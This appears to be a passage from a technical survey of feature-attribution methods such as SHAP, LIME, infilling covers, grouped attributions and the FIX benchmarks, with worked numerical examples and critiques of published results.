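The model f therefore receives exactly the same rows in two procedures that look different. In one, the analyst puts the binning step in front of the model and explains the original person against the original background B. In the other, the analyst leaves the model alone and explains a person with a binned age against a background with binned ages:

KernelSHAP(f∘q, x, B) = KernelSHAP(f, q(x), q(B)).

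Here f∘q means "bin, then predict". The equation is exact as long as both runs use the same feature subsets. Patel checked it on 12 people in two conditions and found a difference of exactly zero. The equation fails for LIME, which draws its perturbations from the unbinned data and fits its line to unbinned ages.

In the credit example, SHAP's attribution of −2.5 is correct, but for a different applicant, a 40-year-old compared under the original formula with people aged 40, 40, 50 and 40. The attribution changes from −10 because the applicant's own points rise by 10 and the background average rises by 2.5, for a net change of 7.5.

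An auditor can check the binned explanation by comparing its total with the recorded score. The average of 42.5 and the attribution of −2.5 add up to 40 points for age, but the lender gave the applicant 30, so the two totals differ by 10. Hwang and colleagues used a weaker criterion, under which an explanation is faithful if its attributions add up to the right decision. If the lender refuses everyone below 60 points and binning raises the applicant's total from 45 to 55, the explanation meets this criterion despite the gap.

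### Why the two studies differ

Both studies found that binning changes the attribution of age, but they reported the change in rank differently. Hwang's team gave the largest shift for any individual, which was 20 places, while Patel reported medians, which showed almost no change. Hwang's team also looked separately at people for whom age ranked first, and so could fall furthest.

The rankings also had different lengths. Patel ranked 12 features, so a feature can move at most 11 places. The income dataset in the other study has only eight features, so a shift of 20 places is possible only if the ranking counts true-or-false columns separately. Hwang and colleagues do not discuss this, but they did encode every categorical feature in such columns. A feature that moved past several columns describing a person's occupation would then move several places.

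Rank correlation also changes little when only one feature moves far. If age falls from first to fifth among 12 features and the four features below it each move up one place, the correlation is still 0.93. Patel's lowest median, 0.979, is the correlation when one feature moves two places and the two it passes each move one. A reader who saw only the correlation could conclude that little had happened in either case.

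The studies also used different models and data, and the 20-place shift came from experiments that retrained the model. In a side experiment, Patel trained a second forest on binned ages. The median change in SHAP's attribution was about twice as large as with the frozen forest and the same number of bins, so retraining may account for some of the gap between the studies. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time on the same data.

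Noise may also have contributed to the shifts, since Hwang's team did not compare them with the variation between repeated runs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, measured such noise by explaining one neural network's credit predictions several times, changing only the random sample of 100 background people. On the Give Me Some Credit data, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature stayed first in about 96% to 97% of runs. These figures cannot be applied to the earlier study, which used a different kind of model.

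The follow-up found small changes in attribution that reordered the features, while Patel found changes that were large relative to noise but did not reorder them. These results are compatible because whether a change reorders features depends on the gaps between their attributions. A change of 0.05 does not reorder two features that contribute 0.30 and 0.10, but a change of 0.002 can reorder two that contribute 0.101 and 0.100.

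### One category, several columns

The true-or-false columns of one-hot encoding can make an explanation repetitive. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a medical model with the columns "smoker = yes" and "smoker = no". An explanation may attribute a person's low risk of lung cancer both to "smoker = no" being true and to "smoker = yes" being false. In Patel's data, a person's occupation would have received 15 separate attributions if he had not hidden the encoding from the explainers.

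A common remedy is to add up the Shapley values of the columns, as the *Pyreal* library does and as Hwang's team did for race. But the sum can differ from the Shapley value the category would get as a single feature.

Suppose a lender adds 12 points for anyone who has both a permanent job and a guarantor. An applicant has both, and the background consists of one person with a temporary job and no guarantor. If job type is a single feature, neither job type nor guarantor earns the points without the other, so each receives 6.

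Now the lender encodes job type as two columns, "permanent" and "temporary". The model adds the 12 points if "permanent" is true, "temporary" is false and there is a guarantor. The rule has not changed for real applicants, but all three columns must now take the applicant's values before the model adds the points, so each column receives 4. Job type gets 4 + 4 = 8 instead of 6, and the guarantor's share drops from 6 to 4 although its encoding is unchanged.

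A second model might ignore the "temporary" column. It would give the same output as the first model for every real applicant, but the columns for job type would now add up to 6. The two models' outputs differ only for a job marked as both permanent and temporary. No real applicant has such a job, but KernelSHAP creates this combination when it mixes columns from two people.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, prove that the sum of the columns' attributions equals the attribution for the whole group if the model adds up a separate term for each group of columns and the groups are statistically independent. The lender's rule breaks the first condition because the effect of a permanent job depends on the guarantor. When the conditions fail, the two numbers generally differ. Amoukou and colleagues simulated a model with one category and three numerical features, and found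 that the category's attribution could change sign depending on the encoding.

Their solution is to add or remove all of a category's columns together. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) reaches the same result through the Owen value, a relative of the Shapley value that averages only over orders in which the columns of one category stay next to each other. The lender's example has four such orders, and the guarantor comes last in two of them, so it receives half of the 12 points and the two columns for job type share the other 6. The paper proves that, for KernelSHAP-style attributions, the Owen values of a category's columns always add up to its Shapley value as a single feature.

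An analyst can avoid the problem by explaining the encoding and the model as a single function, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* does. In the race results from Hwang's team, merging categories changed the number of columns as well as their meaning, so the summing may have caused some of the differences.

### What an auditor should fix in advance

An auditor should first establish what the model received when it made the decision. If the lender scored exact ages, the explanation should use exact ages, and its total should match the recorded score. If the lender scored age bands, an explanation in those bands is correct, and the auditor should ask why the lender chose them. To do so, the auditor needs the unprocessed data and a record of the bin edges, the value that represents each bin and any merged categories. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover such data-engineering decisions.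 Settling these decisions before anyone computes an explanation stops a company from trying several encodings and showing the most convenient one.

These records are needed even when a model predicts well. In Patel's experiment, the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of predictive quality, was 0.914 with exact ages and never fell below 0.910 with binned ages. A company that checked only this number would have concluded that binning was harmless, even though binning changed most people's SHAP attributions by more than the noise.

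The auditor should also specify the explainer's settings, including how it treats one-hot columns. LIME's standard software bins every numerical feature into four ranges unless the user turns this off, so two teams can use different encodings without knowing it. With SHAP, the choice of background people matters, and agreement between repeated runs is not enough to justify it. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* tested a method that replaces the background data with a small set of typical cases. Repeated runs agreed closely, but on the Give Me Some Credit data their top three features often differed from those in explanations that used the full training data.

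The same paper advises analysts to run SHAP several times and report the spread of results. An auditor comparing two encodings needs these repeated runs to tell whether a difference exceeds the noise, and should decide beforehand whether to judge the difference by the size of the attribution, its rank or both. One run of KernelSHAP on 9,000 credit applicants took the researchers about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, so an auditor may have to limit the repeated runs to a sample of the decisions.

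## How are explanations built from parts of an input?

Single pixels and letters are poor features for explanations, so explanation methods often use larger parts of an input, such as an area of a photograph or a word. They cover or delete some of the parts, run the model again and record how the output changes. LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) established this approach. Newer methods often keep the same procedure but change what replaces a missing part.

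### LIME on a photograph

Suppose that a classifier labels a photograph "Eskimo dog" and a user wants to know which areas led to the label. LIME proceeds in six steps:

1. A segmentation algorithm cuts the photograph into k segments, each a patch of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. LIME draws many random on/off vectors z = (z₁, …, zₖ), where zᵢ = 1 means that segment i stays and zᵢ = 0 means that it goes.
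3. From each vector it rebuilds an image, with the original pixels in the segments that stay and a cover, such as a plain colour, over the others.
4. It runs the model on every rebuilt image and records the probability of "Eskimo dog".
5. It gives each image the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ controls how fast the weight falls with distance.
6. It fits a linear model g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₖzₖ by minimising the weighted squared gaps between g(z) and the recorded probabilities. The coefficient wᵢ is the attribution of segment i.

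*Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) gives 1,000 as the typical number of rebuilt images. To keep explanations short, Ribeiro and colleagues selected a few segments with the lasso, a regression method that sets weak coefficients to zero, then fitted weights for only those segments. By default, LIME's software uses ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients but keeps them all.

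Ribeiro and colleagues wanted LIME to give a local explanation, but the rebuilt images can be far from the original. If LIME flips a fair coin for each of 50 segments, it covers about 25 in a typical image, and fewer than 15 in only about one image in 770. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) contrasts this with LIME's intended behaviour and changes how LIME draws the vectors that determine which segments to cover. In their original paper, Ribeiro and colleagues also drew the number of segments to keep at random, which would produce nearly intact images more often than coin flips alone.

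### The same structure in text and in SHAP

For text, the on/off vector has one entry for each distinct word, and switching a word off deletes every occurrence of it from the sentence, as *bLIMEy* (2019) describes. The classifier may convert words into long lists of numbers, but the explanation can still name words because the reconstruction returns ordinary text.

The simplified inputs of Lundberg and Lee are on/off vectors too. Their explanation is again a linear function of the vector, so they treat LIME as a member of the same family. KernelSHAP differs from LIME in how it weights the rebuilt inputs. With M features, of which s are on, the weight is

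(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ],

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from M. With ten segments, an image that shows only one of them gets a weight of 0.1, as does an image that hides only one. An image that shows five gets about 0.0014, or one seventieth as much. In LIME, by contrast, the weight falls as the image gets further from the original.

The SHAP formula gives infinite weight to the intact input and to the input with every part off, so the linear model must match the real one exactly on both. Every SHAP explanation therefore starts from the model's output for the input with every part off, and someone has to decide what that input looks like.

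### Why "off" has no fixed meaning

Most models for images and tables need a complete input, so an explainer cannot leave a part out and has to fill it with something else. Descriptions of LIME differ on what it uses for images. Ribeiro and colleagues describe greying out segments, Lundberg and Lee describe an average of neighbouring pixels, and Lindl and colleagues describe the segment's own mean colour, which is the default in the LIME software.

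The colour used to cover segments can greatly change the result. In a preprint, Sokol and Flach tested a photograph that a model classified as "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. They then covered every segment but one. The probability was still 77% when they covered each segment with its own mean colour, but only 9% when they used black. Mean colours turn a photograph into a coarse mosaic, in which the dog's outline may remain visible. The journal version, *Interpretable representations in explainable AI* (Sokol and Flach, 2024), reports 84% for the same photograph intact, 78% under mean colour and 15% under black. A different random colour for each segment gave 56%, probably because the edges between segments still showed.

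An example with two segments shows how a weak cover affects an explanation. The table gives the model's output for each on/off vector, first with a black cover and then with one that hardly hides the first segment.

| Segments left on | Output with black cover | Output with weak cover on the first segment |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the first | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the second | 0.3 | 0.8 |
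| Neither | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If all four images have equal weight, a segment's regression coefficient is the average output with the segment on minus the average with it off. With the black cover, the first segment's coefficient is (0.9 + 0.7)/2 − (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.6 and the second's is (0.9 + 0.3)/2 − (0.7 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2. With the weak cover, the first's is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 and the second's is 0.85 − 0.65 = 0.2, so the ranking reverses even though the model and the photograph are the same. The linear model fits all four outputs perfectly in both cases, so a good fit is not evidence that the cover worked.

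To see how common the problem is, Sokol and Flach covered random sets of segments in images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They tried 11 colouring rules and cut the images into 5 to 40 segments. Filling segments with their mean colour changed the model's output least, and the gap from the other rules widened as the number of segments grew, because small segments are often nearly uniform in colour. The other rules performed about equally well. Sokol and Flach advise against using mean colour, but warn that their results may not hold for other models and images.

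They also use the finding to question a famous LIME study in which background snow influenced a model that distinguished wolves from Eskimo dogs. A patch of snow covered with its mean colour, off-white, still looks like snow. However, this flaw would usually make LIME understate the role of snow, so it does not obviously undermine the study's conclusion that snow mattered.

### When the cover itself changes the prediction

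When blacking out part of an image causes a large drop in a model's output, lost information may not be the only cause. The model may not have been trained on photographs with black holes, and the holes themselves may push its output towards one class. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) studies this effect, known as missingness bias. In its example, a model detects a tumour in a brain scan, but blacking out irrelevant patches changes its answer to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Because the output for "tumour" dropped, LIME would count those patches as evidence of a tumour.

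The usual measure of missingness bias compares how often a model predicts each class for intact inputs and for inputs with randomly chosen features covered. A shift between the two is not always a mistake, since "healthy" is a sensible answer when the tumour is hidden. But Sridhar and colleagues found that the shift persisted even when they never covered the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

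Earlier remedies include retraining the model on covered inputs and changing its architecture. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and replace its class scores s with Ws + b. They choose the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected prediction for a covered input matches the model's prediction for the intact one. With two classes, W and b contain only six numbers in total. On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP rankings computed from the corrected scores did better on the sufficiency test.

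However, the resulting explanation describes the corrected model, not the one that made the original prediction. The fitting also uses "tumour" as the target when the random cover hides the tumour, so the correction may remove part of the model's proper response to missing evidence along with the bias.

Vision transformers process an image as a set of separate patches, so an explainer can literally remove parts of the image by dropping patches from the set. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples of images that these models still classify correctly after losing patches, while ResNet-50, a convolutional network, misclassifies the masked versions. This advantage depends on dropping the patches. The model that missed the visible tumour was also a vision transformer, but its input contained black patches.

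### Filling the gap with plausible content

Another option is to replace the missing part with something that could have been there. Lindl and colleagues tried eight simple colouring rules for covering segments of a photograph of a sticking plaster, including black and the mean colour of neighbouring segments. LIME did not rank the plaster first under any of them. The cover may resemble the plaster's own colour, and even a contrasting cover preserves its shape. When they instead filled the gaps with LaMa, a neural network that paints in missing areas of an image, LIME ranked the plaster first. The model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, also suggested that the plaster mattered.

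Generated content can be less realistic than a flat colour. Lindl and colleagues compared altered and real photographs by the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ in the internal values they produce in a neural network, so a lower score is better. The infilling network LaMa scored 6.7, mean colour scored 30.5, and DeepFill, an older infilling network, scored 56.5.

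An infill can also look realistic without removing the object. In one photograph, LaMa redrew three rose hips that were supposed to be removed, because traces of them remained around the edge of the gap. Lindl and colleagues therefore widened the gaps by a few pixels. With eight extra pixels, the rose hips disappeared and the model's confidence dropped sharply. In the two-segment example, if the infill always restored the first segment perfectly, the last two outputs would be 0.9 and 0.7, and the first segment would get a weight of 0.

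Whether redrawing the rose hips is an error depends on what it means for a segment to be absent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the model's average output given the features that remain. If the rest of the photograph makes rose hips almost certain, an infill that follows this definition should redraw them, because the hidden segment adds little to what is already visible. But someone who wants to know how the model would respond without the fruit needs an infill that removes it.

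Sokol and Flach consider words deleted from a text truly removed, since text classifiers accept inputs of different lengths. But deletion can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad", and Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *LIME-LLM* that a classifier trained on natural sentences is unreliable on such fragments. Their method leaves every word marked 1 unchanged and uses a large language model to fill the gaps. An earlier method, LLiMe, let a language model paraphrase freely, which could change grammar, vocabulary and tone together and made it hard to isolate the effect of one word.

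Mihaila and colleagues tested the methods on 150 short texts in which people had marked the words that justified the label. The scores below measure how well each method ranked the marked words above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Sentiment | Hate speech | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
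| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM scored highest on all three tasks. Broken text, which Mihaila and colleagues blame for LIME's poor results, does not fully explain LIME's score of 0.255 on the grammar task. Noise from broken text would pull a score towards 0.5, and reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.745, better than any method in the table. SHAP also deleted words and scored 0.544. Something else, perhaps the way the test handled positive and negative weights, probably lowered LIME's scores, so comparing LIME-LLM with SHAP better shows what infilling adds. The test measures agreement with people, but a classifier may rely on words that no person would mark.

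LIME-LLM's filler is not always neutral either. For each explanation it produces 20 texts, and in half of them the language model chooses replacements meant to push the prediction towards another label, such as "great" for "terrible". Switching a word off in these texts replaces it with opposing evidence, which may change the output more than deleting it would.

### What binned tables lose

For text and images, each on/off vector corresponds to exactly one rebuilt input once the cover is fixed. For binned tables, a vector can correspond to many inputs, because LIME's code for a numerical column records only whether a value falls in the same bin as the value of the person whose prediction it explains.

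Suppose this person is 70 and the bins are under 40, 40 to 79, and 80 or over. A one stands for any age from 40 to 79, and a zero stands for any other age. To turn a zero back into an age, LIME has to pick one of the two outer bins at random and then draw an age from it, so the same vector can produce different rows.

Merging the outer bins can hide a strong effect. Suppose the model predicts a risk of 10% for people under 40, 50% for the middle bin and 90% for the oldest. If half of the "off" ages come from each outer bin, their average risk is 50%, the same as the person's own predicted risk, and age gets a weight of zero. If three quarters come from the oldest bin, the average is 70% and the weight becomes −20 percentage points. Sokol and Flach show more generally that the coefficients in ordinary linear regression depend on how many sampled rows share each on/off code and on the average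 prediction for those rows. Someone could therefore manipulate an explanation by choosing the sample, without changing the model or the bins.

Sampling complete rows before encoding them solves part of the problem, because it avoids the random step back from code to row. Sokol and Flach also propose replacing fixed bins with a decision tree, which splits the data where the model's predictions differ. In the example, a tree would split at 40 and 80 and keep the three groups apart, with predictions of 10%, 50% and 90%. The tree can also replace the linear model as the explanation, and it can express combinations of conditions, such as high age and low income. *LIMEtree* (2020) applies trees to image segments and explains several classes at once.

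Sokol and Flach compared trees with quartile bins, LIME's usual choice, by measuring how similar the outcomes were within each cell of the partition on four public datasets. For Boston house prices, a tree with 80 leaves did better than quartile bins with 441 occupied cells. For a diabetes dataset, a tree with 224 leaves did better than quartile bins with 428. The test favours trees because their splits are chosen to make outcomes within a leaf similar, whereas quartile bins are set without using the outcomes. It also used the true outcomes instead of a model's predictions. The results show that trees can describe a pattern with fewer cells, but a person could hardly read an explanation with 80 leaves.

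### Does the representation fix the question?

The evidence on covers supports Sokol and Flach's claim that the representation determines the question, as long as the representation includes the rule for switching a part off. Covering part of a scan with a black patch tells a radiologist whether the model still reports a tumour when the patch is there. Other researchers have replaced lesions with realistic healthy tissue, according to a survey in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025). This tells her whether the model would still report a tumour if the area looked healthy, which is closer to a question she might ask.

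But the representation only partly determines the explanation. In the age example, the weight changed from 0 to −20 points because the sample changed, while the bins stayed the same. Two conflicting explanations can also address the same question. If the user wants to know how much the model relies on the first of two segments, a cover that leaves the segment recognisable does not test this, so the weight of 0.1 does not establish the answer.

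Sokol and Flach recommend checking how the model responds to covered inputs before choosing a cover. In the two-segment example, an output of 0.6 with everything covered should make the analyst suspect that the cover hides too little. A low output is less informative, because missingness bias can also produce it. The analyst may have to repeat the check for each image. White and black covers performed almost equally well across the ImageNet photographs, but Sokol and Flach note that white may hide little in their picture of the Eskimo dog, which stands in front of snow.

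## Which input features should be grouped together?

Some features affect a model's output only in combination, so separate attributions cannot describe their effect correctly. The simplest example is the product p(x) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), with zero as the baseline. The output is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise.

The insertion error, which You, Qu and colleagues (2025) define in *Sum-of-Parts*, measures how badly a set of attributions describes such a function. For every subset S of the features, it compares the output gained by adding S to an empty input with the sum of the attributions αᵢ of all groups Gᵢ that lie entirely within S:

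InsErr(S) = | p(x_S) − p(0) − Σ αᵢ |.

Here x_S keeps the features in S and sets the others to zero. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ have separate attributions α₁ and α₂. Adding x₁ alone gains nothing, so the error is |α₁|. Adding x₂ alone gives an error of |α₂|, and adding both gives |1 − α₁ − α₂|. A sum of absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the sum, so the total is

|α₁| + |α₂| + |1 − α₁ − α₂| ≥ |α₁ + α₂ + 1 − α₁ − α₂| = 1.

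The Shapley values, ½ and ½, reach this minimum of 1, but so do attributions of 1 and 0, or 0 and 0. If a single group holds both features and has an attribution of 1, the total error is 0, because the group's attribution counts only when both features are present, which is exactly when the output is 1.

The error arises because the function multiplies the two features, and it would arise even if they were independent coin flips. You and colleagues speak of correlated features when describing such functions, but the example doesn't require statistical correlation.

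### Longer formulas

The same paper proves lower bounds on the error of separate attributions for two kinds of longer formula. For a product of any number of features, the bound applies to the deletion error, which compares the output lost by deleting a set of features S with the sum of the attributions of every group that loses a member. For a sum of two overlapping products, such as x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, the bound applies to the insertion error. Grouping can bring both errors to zero for any polynomial, using one group for the features of each term.

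After computing the bounds for up to 20 features, You and colleagues fitted exponential curves and conjectured that the growth continues. A growing total does not mean that separate attributions get worse for a typical subset, because the number of subsets also doubles with each added feature. At 20 features, their curve for the deletion error gives a total of about 185,000 over 1,048,576 subsets, or 0.18 per subset. This is less than the 0.25 per subset for x₁x₂, where the smallest total is 1 over four subsets. For two overlapping products of 18 features in all, attributions of zero for every feature give a total insertion error of only 128 over 262,144 subsets, because few subsets contain a complete product.

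The theorems concern additive self-attributing models, which compute a prediction as a sum of contributions from features or groups of features. You et al. conclude that such a model cannot perform well with one contribution per feature, but their proof shows only that the contributions fail to describe what happens when a feature is missing. The model can still predict correctly because each contribution may depend on the whole input. For example, it can add ½ and ½ to predict 1 at (1, 1).

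Grouping also helps only if the groups fit the function. The table shows the smallest possible total insertion error for x₁x₂ + x₃ at (1, 1, 1).

| Grouping | Smallest total insertion error |
|---|---|
| x₁ with x₂, x₃ alone | 0 |
| Three separate features | 2 |
| x₁ with x₃, x₂ alone | 2 |
| All three together | 4 |

Grouping the wrong pair of features is no better than keeping all three separate. Putting all three in one group is worse, because the group's attribution counts only when all three are present, even though four smaller subsets already produce an output of 1.

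### Learning the groups

Nobody can read the terms of a formula off an image classifier, so the Sum-of-Parts method learns its groups. It builds a self-explaining model around an existing network h, called the backbone, whose weights stay fixed:

f(x) = c₁h(g₁ ⊙ x) + … + c_m h(g_m ⊙ x).

Each mask gᵢ has ones for the members of a group and zeros for everything else, which blacks out the rest of the image. For each group, a trainable attention module scores the features (image patches or text tokens) and selects the top 20%. The backbone then makes a separate prediction from each group. Another attention module sets the weights cᵢ, many of them to zero so that people have fewer groups to read. Training uses the correct final answers but no labels for the groups. The 20% cut-off blocks the gradients that training needs, so the training loss includes a factor that measures how much higher the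 module scores the selected features than the others.

Weiqiu You and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-S (photographs with outlined objects), CosmoGrid (simulated maps of matter in the universe) and MultiRC (judging whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct). They turned SHAP, LIME and other attribution methods into predictors by giving the backbone only the 20% of features each method ranked highest. FRESH selects one group by attention scores, and BagNet adds up predictions from fixed patches.

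| Model | ImageNet-S, error rate | CosmoGrid, mean squared error | MultiRC, error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified backbone | 9.7% | 0.009 | 31.8% |
| Sum-of-Parts | 26.7% | 0.025 | 36.6% |
| SHAP, top 20% | 30.6% | 0.028 | 45.5% |
| LIME, top 20% | 32.7% | 0.049 | 47.5% |
| RISE (random masks), top 20% | 73.2% | 0.036 | 36.6% |
| FRESH | 53.7% | – | 38.6% |
| BagNet | 50.1% | – | – |

Sum-of-Parts had the lowest error of the self-attributing models on both image tasks and tied with RISE on MultiRC. But it could use up to 20 groups, which together may cover the whole input, while SHAP and LIME each had one. Its error on photographs stopped improving at about five groups and was six percentage points higher with two. That suggests an error of about 33% with two groups, which is no better than SHAP or LIME with one. Much of its advantage may therefore come from the number of groups.

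Sum-of-Parts misclassified nearly three times as many photographs as the backbone. Its explanation is exact for the new model, but it doesn't explain the backbone's own prediction or show how the backbone combined the patches inside a group. If a single group held the whole image, the model would be the backbone again, with its original accuracy and no useful explanation.

The group generator could also encode the label in the shape of a mask, which would make the weights uninformative. To check this, You and colleagues trained classifiers to guess the label from the masks alone. A convolutional network did no better than chance, at 0.10% accuracy, but a linear classifier reached 2.62%, so the masks do carry some information about the label. Masks from many rival methods gave about the same result. The groups matched the outlined objects better than any rival's, with an average overlap of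 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when online workers guessed the predicted class from the groups, no method was clearly best.

The CosmoGrid task is to predict two properties of the universe from a map: Ω_m, the share of its energy density that is matter, and σ₈, a measure of how unevenly the matter is spread. Voids, the large regions of low density, contributed 50.7% of the prediction of Ω_m on average and 41.5% for σ₈. Clusters, the small dense spots, contributed 34.0% and 28.5%. Many voids each accounted for an entire prediction, which agrees with earlier research that found voids most important in maps with little noise.

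These figures come from simulated maps and a model whose squared error is almost three times the backbone's. A group can also count as a cluster when just over 1.5% of its pixels are very dense, so most of its area may be something else. You et al. question whether the importance of voids is surprising, since voids cover much more of the sky than clusters do.

### Comparing groups with what experts use

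A group of features can improve predictions without corresponding to anything a specialist would recognise. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) tests whether groups do correspond to something specialists recognise. Its six datasets cover maps of matter, simulated brightness measurements of supernovae and other objects, politeness in Wikipedia editors' discussions, emotion in Reddit comments, chest X-rays, and images from gallbladder surgery.

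For each dataset, experts helped specify a function ExpertAlign, which gives a group ĝ a score from 0 to 1. In the surgery images, surgeons had outlined the liver, gallbladder and hepatocystic triangle, a small area beside the gallbladder. ExpertAlign is the group's best overlap with any outlined structure, measured as the area they share divided by the area they cover together. The X-rays use the same formula, but a segmentation model drew the outlines. The other datasets use formulas that don't need outlines, such as one that measures how closely the words in a group match a list of apologies.

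The benchmark then combines the scores of a whole set of groups Ĝ:

FIXScore(Ĝ, x) = (1/d) Σᵢ aᵢ.

Here aᵢ is the average ExpertAlign of the groups that contain input feature i, or 0 if no group contains it. The results for images follow.

| Groups | Gallbladder surgery | Chest X-ray | Maps of matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image as one group | 0.4648 | 0.2154 | 0.5483 |
| Random | 0.1084 | 0.0427 | 0.5505 |
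| Square patches | 0.0327 | 0.0999 | 0.5555 |
| Quickshift segments | 0.2664 | 0.3419 | 0.5492 |
| Watershed segments | 0.2806 | 0.1452 | 0.5590 |
| Segment Anything | 0.3642 | 0.3151 | 0.5521 |
| Clusters of segments | 0.2839 | 0.2627 | 0.5515 |

On images of gallbladder surgery, putting the whole image in one group scores higher than Segment Anything, a large model built to outline objects, even though a single group separates nothing. This follows from the formula. The group contains every outlined structure and covers the entire image, so its overlap with a structure equals the fraction of the image that the structure fills. Every pixel gets the overlap with the largest structure as its score, so the overall score of 0.4648 only means that the largest outlined structure fills about 46% of an average image.

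Suppose the liver fills 46% of an image, the gallbladder 10% and the triangle 4%, with no outlined structure in the remaining 40%. Three groups that match these structures perfectly score 0.60, because the uncovered pixels count as zero. A method that finds the gallbladder and the triangle perfectly but misses the liver scores only 0.14, while a single group containing the whole image scores 0.46. Adding the whole image as a fourth group to the three perfect ones raises their score from 0.60 to 0.62, because the empty 40% then scores above zero. The score therefore depends heavily on area, although a surgeon may care most about a small structure.

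The ranking is more informative on the X-rays, where no single structure dominates. Quickshift and Segment Anything clearly beat patches and random groups there. On the maps of matter, random groups score about as well as every method in the table. On the time series, clustering scores 0.2622, while slices of equal length score at most 0.0555.

The results for text seem to favour small units.

| Groups | Politeness | Emotion |
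|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 0.6070 | 0.0103 |
| Sentences | 0.6109 | 0.0120 |
| Phrases | 0.6351 | 0.0198 |
| Words | 0.6851 | 0.1182 |
| Clusters of words | 0.6680 | 0.0912 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that single words appear to be the most expert-aligned features. For politeness, however, their formula guarantees this result, because splitting a group into single words can never lower the score, whatever the text. The formula averages the similarity between a group's words and each category of polite expression, then takes the highest average. For example, if "sorry" matches apologies at 0.9 and gratitude at 0.5, and "thanks" matches apologies at 0.5 and gratitude at 0.9, each word scores 0.9 alone, but the group scores only 0.7, its average for either category.

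The emotion formula has a similar problem. It includes the average distance between the words in a group, which is zero for a single word, so "furious" and "the" both get about 0.76. The reported average for words is much lower, so the software must differ from the formula, perhaps in which positions it counts. Neither result shows that a psychologist would rather read an explanation in words than in phrases.

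FIXScore is also calculated without reference to the model. A group that matches the liver exactly gets the maximum score even if the liver has no effect on the model's prediction. The benchmark can show whether a specialist would recognise the groups, but a separate test is needed to find out whether they matter to the prediction.

### Explanations in free text

A language model can explain itself in sentences, which have no masks to compare with an outline. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) adapts the benchmark to such explanations. A language model drafted a list of criteria from the literature for seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine, and experts revised it. One criterion for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is that patients over 65 are more likely to progress rapidly.

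An evaluating language model then scores each explanation in four stages:

1. It splits the explanation into separate claims and merges repetitions.
2. It rejects claims that the input does not support or that do not explain the prediction. On average, 76.8% of claims pass.
3. For each criterion, it gathers the related claims and rates the group as a complete match (1), a partial match (0.5) or no match (0).
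4. It gives each claim the best score of any group it belongs to, and averages over all the claims, including the rejected ones.

Grouping matters here because a criterion may need several facts at once. For example, a high temperature and a fast heart rate may together meet a criterion that neither would meet alone. If an explanation contains these two claims, one that partly matches another criterion, and two that the input doesn't support, it scores (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.5.

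The score is an average over the explanation's claims, not over the input, so it does not penalise omissions. An explanation with only one claim scores 1 if that claim matches fully, even if it leaves out everything else a doctor would consider.

In January 2026, Havaldar and colleagues tested four styles of prompt on six language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Average scores reached 0.916 for emotion and 0.907 for maps of matter, but ranged from 0.300 to 0.562 for sepsis. Elaborate prompts did not reliably help, and models that predicted more accurately did not consistently give more expert-aligned explanations.

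The evaluator, GPT-5-mini, was also one of the six models, but rankings from two other evaluators broadly agreed with its rankings at the top and bottom. Six doctoral students checked the pipeline on 35 explanations, and domain experts reviewed 10 to 20 per task. As with FIX, a high score does not show that the explanation is faithful. A model may mention a fast heart rate because textbooks do, even if something else produced its prediction.

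### Tokens, words, sentences or passages

The tokens in a language model's prompt group naturally into words, the words into sentences, and the sentences into passages. To attribute an answer to any of these units, an analyst must choose a number to explain, such as the probability of that answer, and run the model on altered prompts.

Tokens are often too small to use as separate features. If a tokeniser splits "unsafe" into "un" and "safe", deleting "un" reverses the meaning instead of removing the word. Words can have the same problem, since deleting "not" from "not approved" also reverses the meaning. A sentence usually makes a complete statement that a reader can check, but a single attribution for the whole sentence doesn't show which detail mattered.

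The cost differs even more. Suppose a prompt has three passages of four sentences, with 15 words in each sentence.

| Unit | Number of units | Altered prompts if each unit goes once | Subsets for exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 180 | 180 | About 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ |
| Sentence | 12 | 12 | 4,096 |
| Passage | 3 | 3 | 8 |

Removing units one at a time takes little compute, but it can fail when information is repeated. If two passages both give the year in which a bridge opened, the model still answers correctly after losing either one, so each gets an attribution of zero. Removing both shows that they matter. Since either passage is enough, the function here is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. It has three terms, so by the theorem it can be described perfectly with three overlapping groups: each passage alone, with an attribution of 1, and the pair, with an attribution of −1.

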